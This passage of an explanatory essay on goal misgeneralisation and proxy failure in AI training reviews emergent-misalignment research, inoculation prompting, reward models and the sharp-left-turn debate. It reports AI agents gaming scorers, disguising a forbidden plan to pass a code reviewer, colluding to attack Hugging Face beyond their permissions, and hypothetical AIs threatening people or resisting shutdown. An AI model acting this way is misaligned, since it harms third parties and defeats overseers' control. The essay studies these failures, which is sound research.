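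Betley's teaching examples favour the first account, because the broad misalignment mostly disappeared when the request gave an innocent reason for writing nearly the same code. Wang and colleagues also found that after training on bad advice, o3-mini's reasoning before it answered more often included mentions of being someone other than ChatGPT, in one case a "bad boy persona".

More direct evidence comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it to the normal model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity made them rarer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*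 (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on four open models, in which strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the character in a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained on bad data. The model processed identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in its activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields. When Nadaf blocked this shared part during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size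 changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was nothing to spread. The fall to zero therefore doesn't by itself show that the character carries the effect from one subject to another. Another of Nadaf's results fits the character account better. When he divided a fixed amount of bad data among four fields, misalignment increased more than simply combining the effects of the separate fields would explain. Bad advice across several fields suggests a bad adviser more strongly than bad advice about medicine alone, which might come from ignorance of medicine.

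### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of an evil character is misleading. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the average fine-tuning example. The greater the distance, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

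Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with normal models instructed to be evil. If fine-tuning simply replaced a good character with a bad one, distance should matter much less than it does. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. The second average is less informative than it looks, because it combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another. But the difference between fine-tuned and instructed models was large in three of the four models they tested.

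Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning a false statement about who may donate blood into part of a computer program. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Different datasets did not always cause the same internal change. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the "misalignment direction" found in that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%.

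These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning produces a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but weaker evidence against the idea that it makes some characters more likely in some contexts. Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of misconduct, and faulty code may suggest a different kind of author than false medical advice does. But this weaker idea fits almost any result unless someone specifies in advance which data imply which character and where that character should appear.

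Nadaf's own data also pose a problem for this account, which implies that an innocent reason for writing insecure code should reduce misalignment. In his model, fine-tuning on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while the same code with a teaching purpose produced 4.5% to 8.0%.

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a third account, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training against harmful requests and fine-tuned it on wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned to a similar degree as the safety-trained model, so losing that training cannot be the whole explanation.

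Emergent misalignment does not fit the misfire test neatly, whichever account of it is right. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours insecure code but sets no standard for answering questions about money. Earlier training did set one, and by that standard the model now does worse than it could. But such questions are not new to the model. Later training has changed the mechanism, whereas a mayfly on a road is using an old mechanism in a new place.

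### Good behaviour that depends on the question

If a model becomes misaligned, its developer can retrain it on good examples. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the resulting misalignment. The examples need not be related to safety. Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of repair more severely by adding reminders of the bad training to the questions.

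Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models did well on the usual questions, but they gave misaligned answers again when asked to write their answers as Python strings.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had similar results. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the prompt requested a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the data.

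In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write recipes, using data in which fish dishes contained poison and other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The misaligned answers were about boredom and making money, although the model had been trained on recipes.

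A safety test may differ from training in the very feature that triggers the bad behaviour. In a hypothetical case, if one conversation in 100 contains the cue and the model misbehaves in 20% of those, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%, and a test of 100 typical questions will probably find none. But someone who uses the model mainly for programming might supply the cue all the time.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

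In inoculation prompting, developers leave bad training data unchanged but put a sentence before each example that asks for the unwanted behaviour or says it is permitted. They omit the sentence when people use the model. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, it normally learned both habits. If every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

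In experiments on emergent misalignment, including the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The sentence's meaning mattered, because an irrelevant sentence of similar form had no such effect.

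Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad example less surprising, so training changes the model less. Each training step raises the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, but 0.95 when the instruction asks for Spanish. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, and the model can learn the examples without becoming more likely to speak Spanish in general. The same reasoning could explain why training on insecure code meant for teaching did less harm in Betley's study.

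*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for reward hacking in two smaller models from the Qwen family. The models exploited a flaw in the tests nearly 100% of the time during training with an added sentence, but hardly ever after the researchers removed that sentence.

But inoculation can also leave misalignment that depends on cues. Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences resembling the inoculation could bring back the bad behaviour, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose. The problem was smaller, but still present, when a model learned from answers it had generated itself or when the training data included reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its released models, which probably involves both self-generated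 answers and reasoning, so the method may work better there than in the harshest of these tests. Inoculation seems worth using, but a developer who tests the model only on prompts that don't resemble the inoculation will overestimate how well it has worked.

### Automated researchers

All these remedies depend on someone guessing what might help and trying it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave that work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten failures that existing tests could measure, including deception, flattery of users, invented facts and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and sharing the results.

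Each agent was scored on the share of the possible improvement its method achieved. Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, for example, would close half the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so an agent gained nothing by improving results on one test if it made no progress on another. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

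The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve, their methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

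The remedies lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The study didn't test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which reward hacking might return.

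The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, they copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed their code. None of these 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Still, the agents' task was to reduce such behaviour in other models, and nobody had asked them to cheat.

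### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

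About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. In a post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and that they then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

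Calling the agents "motivated" is a judgement based mainly on records of what they wrote and did. Those records are not fully reliable, since 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze. But a long joint effort to make a scorer accept cheating is hard to explain as a series of accidents.

Whether this was a misfire depends on what training favoured. If OpenAI trained the agents on tasks with automatic scorers, as developers commonly do, learning what a scorer would accept would often have helped them earn reward. OpenAI presumably wanted agents that solve tasks within the limits it set. The agents could have reported that they could not solve the task honestly, which by that standard would clearly have been better than the attack.

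It is less clear that a change in conditions caused the behaviour. The agents may already have been cheating scorers in training, in which case the attack was reward hacking on a larger scale. Or they may have attacked the scorer because the tasks were unusually hard, or because they could communicate in a way that training had not allowed. That would make the attack a misfire and a good example of goal misgeneralisation, since the agents stayed very competent. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would have to compare the agents' behaviour in training and in the evaluation.

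Conditions probably differed from training in one respect, since evaluation scores normally don't alter the agent. If the agents were pursuing the score, they resembled the game agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released form, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test was designed around a failure OpenAI already knew about, and the models trained on poisoned fish recipes also scored zero until someone mentioned the sea, so Astra's score doesn't show that it would stay within its permissions in other situations.

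## What makes a mechanism generalise well or badly?

Some mechanisms keep working after their surroundings change enormously, while others fail after a small change. People raise children in cities full of things no forager ever saw, but a lit sheet on the ground is enough to make a flying insect turn over and crash. Trained systems vary in the same way. GPT-6 Astra worked out games it had not been trained on, but the CoinRun agent ran past a coin because someone had moved it.

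A mechanism generalises if it still serves its target, the result for which selection or training favoured it, in situations unlike those that shaped it. Whether it does so depends on at least five things:

1. how far the new conditions lie from the old ones
2. whether the old conditions ever separated the proxy from the target
3. how many independent cues the mechanism uses
4. how hard anything pursues the proxy
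5. whether errors lead to correction in time

### A limit on errors

A theorem from machine learning gives distance a precise meaning. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a program that sorts things into two classes, such as a spam filter. Engineers train it on email from many existing users and then give it to a new user, whose email is different. The theorem limits how often it can go wrong there:

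error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The error in the old setting is how often the program is wrong about the kind of data it learned from. The distance, d, depends on the rules that the program could have learned. Take any two of them and measure how often they disagree in each setting. Half of d is the largest change in that rate for any pair of rules. To find λ, take the single rule that does best across both settings, and add its error rate in one to its error rate in the other. (Engineers have to estimate d from samples, which adds a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

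The proof compares the learned rule with that best single rule. In the new setting, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They can disagree more often there than in the old setting, but by at most ½d. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose a program can learn only two rules for recognising doors, one by colour and one by shape. In the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is, so the rules never disagree and neither makes errors. In a new maze they disagree on 40% of objects, and the shape rule is always right. Then ½d is 0.4 and λ is 0, so the bound on the program's error rate is 40%. The program will reach that rate if it learned the colour rule and make no errors if it learned the shape rule, but engineers can't use the bound to work out which rule it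 learned.

Distance in this sense depends little on how different two places look. Changing the wallpaper leaves d at zero unless the new wallpaper is red. At night, a lamp may change little except the direction of the brightest light, but a flying insect's reflex for staying upright depends on that direction.

The last term, λ, covers cases where the right answer itself has changed, as it had for Taiwanese boys who grew up with girls who were not their sisters. If a mechanism can detect only a shared childhood, no rule it could follow works well in both settings, and more experience of the first setting won't help.

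Engineers can estimate d, the difference between the old and new settings, without knowing any right answers in the new one. They train a second program to tell old examples from new ones, and the worse it does, the closer the settings are. But they can't calculate λ, the combined error of the best single rule for both settings, without right answers from the new setting. They usually lack those, so they have to assume that some rule works well in both.

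The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large distance removes the guarantee without making failure certain. Distance can even weaken bad behaviour. For example, language models fine-tuned on bad examples gave fewer malicious answers to questions further from those examples.

The theorem applies much better to predictions than to goals. A spam filter's decisions don't change which emails arrive next, but an agent's actions determine which situations it faces next, so an agent with a wrong goal may spend most of its time in situations that were once rare. The theorem also counts every error equally. Suppose a game takes 100 moves, and heading for the coin requires the same move as heading for the wall in 98 of them. An agent that heads for the wall makes the wrong move only 2% of the time, yet it may never collect the coin.

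### Evidence that separates two rules

The program that learned colour went wrong because nothing in its training separated colour from shape. Cuckoos laid in the nests of the reed warbler's ancestors often enough that an egg in the nest was not always the bird's own, so selection could favour birds that told the difference. Mayflies had no such history with asphalt or solar panels, so selection could not favour females that told them from water.

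Even a few cases in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour can help a mechanism generalise well, as they did when the coin was moved in a few CoinRun levels. They don't help if the wrong rule reduces reward or fitness too rarely for training or selection to correct it.

### One cue or several

A solar panel can fool a mayfly because it reproduces the cue she relies on most. Suppose another animal checks three cues, each present on 10% of bad objects and 90% of good ones. If the cues occur independently within each group, an animal that requires all three will accept only 0.1% of bad objects, but also only about 73% of good ones.

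The calculation fails if one cause can produce several cues at once. For example, if a family adopted a baby girl, its son could both grow up with her and see his mother care for her as a baby. Two cues to kinship would then protect him from mistaking her for a biological sister little better than one would.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to drives. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and other parts of the brain arbitrate between them. In their view, the drives together track fitness better when they balance each other than when one dominates, as happens in addiction.

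One machine example is a population of programs that evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. If all of them play rock, a mutant that plays paper takes over, then one that plays scissors, and the population cycles through the three moves without improving. A varied population forces its members to find strategies that work against many opponents. Similarly, Anthropic's automated researchers needed several tests to develop training methods that generalised.

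Having several different proxies for a goal doesn't help if they all leave out the same part of it. A celibate monk still has hunger, thirst and a fear of heights to balance his wish for approval, but none of these drives leads him to have children.

### Rat tails, drugs and newborn opossums

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid for dead rats, then offered one cent for each rat's tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats to collect more tails. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

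John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story to introduce what they call proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy for a goal, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to that goal. The version in economics is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

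The officials could hardly have avoided using a proxy. They couldn't count the living rats, let alone work out how much any one resident had reduced their number. They also couldn't foresee everything people might do for a cent. John and colleagues think brains and evolving species face the same limits, and also need a common scale on which to rank their options.

The pressure arises when something rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal. Those ways are often easier, as breeding a rat is easier than catching one in a sewer. Nobody has to intend the result, since random variation will eventually produce the easier methods and selection will keep them.

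Newborn opossums show how a proxy can be gamed without intention. They must crawl to their mother's teats and latch on, and a 1920 report described 18 of them competing for 13 teats. Speed is a reasonable proxy for health, so the race may help mothers raise the stronger young. But marsupial newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, and an infant that puts its growth into its arms can beat a healthier rival that grew evenly.

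John and colleagues treat dopamine as the brain's proxy for value. Bursts of dopamine follow unexpected rewards and strengthen whatever led to those rewards. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue them. With repeated use, the brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, and ordinary activities become less appealing.

Simpler cases come from institutions. The Lincoln Electric company once paid its typists per keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping one key over and over.

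Selection limits how far a proxy can drift from the goal it stands for, because a firm that rewards the wrong things for too long will go bankrupt and a peacock with too large a tail will die. John and colleagues expect the worst failures where whoever sets the proxy faces no such pressure. Economists have shown that employers should tie less pay to a measure that workers can distort, which helps to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage.

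Each example is persuasive, but together they don't prove that one mechanism explains them all. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their proposal that failure becomes more likely in more complex systems. In reply to their commentators, they distinguish closed proxy failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it less accurate, from open failure, in which the proxy is poor for some other reason. The rat tails were a closed failure. A mayfly laying eggs on a road seems to be an open one, because nobody built the road to attract mayflies. Relying more on a proxy can still help in an open failure, but it tends to make a closed one worse.

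### Too much of a good proxy

A proxy can also do harm without anyone cheating, simply because resources are limited. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which we care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best we can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But suppose we can measure only happiness, and we push it as high as possible, starting with 3 of each. One possible route is this:

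| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so more happiness raises the true value. Once those run out, each gain in happiness uses up resources that beauty needs, and the true value falls well below where it began. The first column alone would still show steady progress.

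Neth builds on a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that when a proxy leaves things out and resources are limited in this way, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. This can still raise the true value slightly, as when the same process starts from 2 of each, with a true value of 4, and ends at 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that something unmeasured matters so much that any situation with the minimum amount of it would be worse than the present. This seems true of most things people care about. But the theorem covers only the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

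### Searching for mistakes

Pursuing a proxy hard also exposes its errors, as image classifiers show. Engineers train a classifier by calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would affect its error, then adjusting those numbers to reduce the error. Anyone with access to the classifier can do the same calculation for the pixels of a picture and change them to increase the error. The resulting picture, called an adversarial input, looks normal to people, but the classifier may confidently mislabel it.

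A simplified example shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a classifier scores a picture made of 150,000 numbers by multiplying each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. Ordinary noise would therefore almost never reveal this weakness, even though a search finds it immediately.

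The 2024 blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reviews possible explanations for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. Careless fitting to the training data can't fully explain them, because an example designed to fool one classifier often fools others in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers use faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. They trained a classifier only on adversarial pictures, such as pictures of birds that had been altered to be classified as bicycles and were labelled "bicycle". It did well on normal pictures, so it had learned a proxy that worked.

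Gilmer and colleagues found that errors can also be too rare for testing to reveal. They trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its learned boundary was wrong in most directions, and a search could find points it misclassified.

The usual defence against pictures that fool a classifier is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly search for such pictures and train the classifier on them with the right labels. After this training, the changes needed to fool a classifier of handwritten digits began to make sense to people. One such change was deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4.

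Gaziv and colleagues then used classifiers trained this way to alter photographs so that people would misidentify them. The changes measured up to 30 units, on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often named the wrong object too, while random changes of the same size had no effect. So human vision has similar weaknesses, which people had probably not noticed because nobody had been able to search for them.

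*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a hopeful sign that machines can learn to see much as people do. A commenter replied that adversarial training may only treat symptoms, since engineers must decide in advance which changes an attacker may make and know the right label for each altered picture. This is fairly easy for a slightly altered photograph of a bird, but much harder for judging whether a complicated plan is good.

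### Reward models

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer a language model gives during training, so they often collect judgements on a sample and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Because the reward model is a proxy for human judgement, this training also favours any answers that the reward model rates higher than people would.

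Neth reports that Gao and colleagues (2023) observed much the same pattern in such training as in the example of happiness and beauty. The real quality of the answers rises and then falls, while the predicted score keeps improving.

Developers commonly limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from the kinds of answers that people have judged. This keeps its answers within the range where the reward model is reliable. Byrnes points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the penalty also rules out unfamiliar strategies, including good ones.

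Another remedy is to use several reward models and require a good score from all of them, although they may all make the same mistake. Neth also considers stopping as soon as things get worse. That works only if somebody notices the decline and the system lets people switch it off. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much harm a long search against a flawed judge can do before anyone stops it.

### Learning too little and learning too much

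A mayfly that lays her eggs on a solar panel never finds out what happened to them, so only selection can correct the error. The CoinRun agent couldn't learn from its mistakes either, because its training had ended.

An animal or machine that keeps learning can generalise better. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning what to want, as when someone tries a new hobby, enjoys it and wants to do it again. He describes training as sculpting desires to fit a reward. He thinks too little sculpting can let old desires persist where they no longer suit, which is goal misgeneralisation, while too much can fit desires to the reward's flaws as well, which leads to reward hacking.

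A fear of spiders is an example of too little sculpting. If the thought of a spider is frightening, meeting a harmless one is frightening too, and nothing in the experience shows that the fear was unnecessary. The fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters, so opportunities to learn don't guarantee correction. Correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

Byrnes illustrates too much sculpting with an imagined future AI whose reward includes approval from people. The AI could get more reward by making people approve of everything it did, using threats against their families. The more accurately it learned what earned reward, the more attractive this option would become.

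Byrnes doubts that it would work to stop an AI's learning after it acquires the intended desire but before it discovers the flaws in its reward, because it may learn the wrong desire first. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people", and the second fits the reward better, since people get annoyed only when they notice.

He thinks people solve the problem partly by learning selectively. He avoids cigarettes, for example, because he knows smoking would give him a desire he doesn't want. The Hindu rule that lifelong celibates should begin before they have any sexual experience may work similarly, by preventing the experience that would strengthen their sexual desire.

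Compassion may also depend on selective learning. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to respond to other people's feelings when they are physically present, then keeps that response without adjusting it when they are absent. That would keep most people from gradually learning to betray absent friends, even though they might often profit from it.

These are hypotheses about brains and about a kind of AI that nobody has built, in which desires are stored separately from beliefs. A commenter on the post questioned how much of morality comes from such instincts. For most of history, people saw slaves suffer without objecting to slavery, and later generations came to oppose it largely through culture and argument. This objection is fair and suggests that people can correct their desires through reasoning as well as reward.

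### Parental care

The blog post *Thoughts about OOD alignment* (OOD means "out of distribution") proposes a mother's attachment to her child as a case in which evolution succeeded. Modern parents have unlimited food, drugs and virtual-reality headsets, but they don't feed their children to death, drug them, or shut them in a beautiful simulation. They also don't stop caring when a child wears unfamiliar clothes. If anything, their care extends too widely, to many things that resemble children, and people can become devoted to an adopted child.

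Parental care clearly works well in modern homes, but if it depends mainly on cues from the child, the conditions that matter to it have changed little. Houses, food and medicine have changed enormously, while babies look, sound and behave much as they always did. Parents also have many cues to go on, and they can correct many of their mistakes because a hungry or hurt child will usually let them know at once.

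Parental care was never unconditional, as infanticide among foragers shows. Few parents withhold it now, but that may be due as much to wealth and law as to the strength of their attachment.

A commenter objected to calling parents' attachment to their children a success. Selection favoured the attachment because it spread genes, but if a two-year-old lost the ability to have children, a parent who cared only about descendants would abandon the child and have another. Human parents don't, and we admire them for it because we share their values. Aliens who had evolved to eat babies would be equally impressed by how reliably evolution had produced that behaviour in them.

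The post's author replied that the claim was that the attachment reliably serves the child, whatever it does for the parent's genes, and that engineers would like an AI to care for people in that way. The commenter admitted misreading the post but still doubted that training a program to look after a simulated child would produce love. It might produce a collection of tricks that kept the child's score high, including ways to exploit flaws in the simulation.

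Whether a mechanism has generalised well depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. When a couple adopt an unrelated child instead of having one of their own, their care has generalised very well by the standard of the child's welfare. By the standard of passing on genes it has misfired, because they leave fewer copies of their genes than they could have. The loss is smaller if they can't have children, because their only alternative is to give more help to nieces and nephews.

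Another commenter asked whether the mechanism has failed when a woman feels maternal towards her dog. The post's author thought this acceptable, because pets seldom take much away from children. That answer depends on how much they take, so it would be less convincing if people began to keep dogs instead of having children.

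## How much does human evolution tell us about training AI?

Natural selection is the only known process that has produced minds as capable as human ones, so some researchers look to it for clues about what AI training will produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take it as a warning. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with present methods, would kill us all.

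Soares made the comparison before the book did, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He pointed out that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Their descendants can, but they still don't eat or mate to spread their genes. They invented condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

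We can set out the argument like this:

1. Training that rewards one result can produce a system that wants many other things, which went with that result during training.
2. Pursuing those things brings about the rewarded result only in conditions like those of training.
3. A more capable system has more options and changes its surroundings, so it creates unfamiliar conditions for itself.
4. Becoming more capable doesn't make a system want the result for which it was trained.

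Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside its training, while its good behaviour will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains its AI in many games to follow instructions, let people switch it off, and answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well, and the company decides that the problem was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable and starts to resist being switched off.

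### From possible to likely

The four premises support the weak conclusion that a trained system can end up with wants that no longer serve the purpose of its training. Few people dispute this, since humans and the CoinRun agent are both examples. Yudkowsky and Soares need the much stronger conclusion that such a mismatch is likely in a very capable AI and would be catastrophic.

Soares argues that training is more likely to teach an AI to think accurately than to give it the goals its developers want. Arithmetic works the same way whatever one is counting, and false beliefs lead to failed plans in every field, so many different kinds of training will teach an AI the same lessons about accurate thinking. Nothing similar pushes its goals towards what its developers want. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it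 is off. A trained willingness to be switched off would therefore have to persist despite the rest of the AI's reasoning.

This explains why good goals wouldn't appear automatically as an AI became more capable. It doesn't show that an AI with good goals would lose them, or that the goals an AI learned would be far from the intended ones.

The human example gives some support to the strong conclusion, but how much depends on how similar evolution and AI training are. To use invented figures, suppose we think it equally likely that processes like evolution produce a serious mismatch 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Seeing one mismatch raises our confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. But if we think there is only a 25% chance that evolution and AI training are the same kind of process, our confidence that the higher figure applies to AI rises only to 0.25 ×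 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%. Most critics of the argument are, in effect, arguing for a lower probability that the two processes are of the same kind.

Good behaviour by present AIs does little to reassure Soares. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. He thinks we have already seen most of the evidence that could warn us in advance, and he admits the awkward consequence that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

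### What evolution trained

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution and AI training have almost nothing relevant in common. Selection adjusted genes, and the genes built brains that learned during life from their own rewards. When an animal died, everything it had learned was lost, and selection changed the next generation's genes only slightly.

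Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human abilities shot up because people began to keep what earlier generations had learned, and no sudden improvement in brains was necessary. AI developers can't get a similar jump this way, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model and don't throw away billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment.

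A commenter replied that humans seem to have made at least two such jumps. Pope may have explained how modern human behaviour arose, but abilities jumped again once enough people who behaved that way lived together. The commenter suspected that the later jump had more to do with intelligence in general than with how evolution happened to produce it.

Pope also denies that modern people are trained systems operating in new conditions. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. Ancestral and modern people are therefore like two agents that start from the same program and train in different mazes. They learn different things, but neither is moved to a new maze after training.

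Pope's objection seems right about the wants that people learn, but not about the rewards they learn them from. People inherit a taste response to sugar that selection shaped when sugar was scarce. That response now operates in new conditions, as an old reward function would if engineers reused it in a new maze. So developers may learn more from the human example about how rewards go wrong than about how a system behaves after training. The objection also doesn't apply to a mayfly drawn to a solar panel, if its response to polarised light is innate.

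According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to do three absurd things:

- build a learner whose own rewards have nothing to do with human values
- give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that built it
- let it run without supervision

He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that has nothing to teach other car makers. The comparison is fair for the first two conditions, but lapses in supervision do happen, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

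Pope still worries that AI progress could speed up sharply if AIs do AI research or collect their own training data. The second concerns him more, because a model gets most of its values from its data, and a model that kept choosing its own data could drift away from human values. But he listed eight methods for improving behaviour and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the methods to clash disastrously with any of the advances. He urged researchers to test these predictions.

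### A designer who goes away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev, who builds humans on purpose 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each person to spread their genes as well as they can. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and rewards that seem sensible, such as pain for injuries and pleasure from sugar when they are hungry. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments, then leaves and returns in 2025 to see the results.

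In this story, Ev stands for a future AI developer and a human lifetime for a training run. Pope's objection about the two levels of evolution no longer applies, because Ev designs the rewards herself and people learn from them directly.

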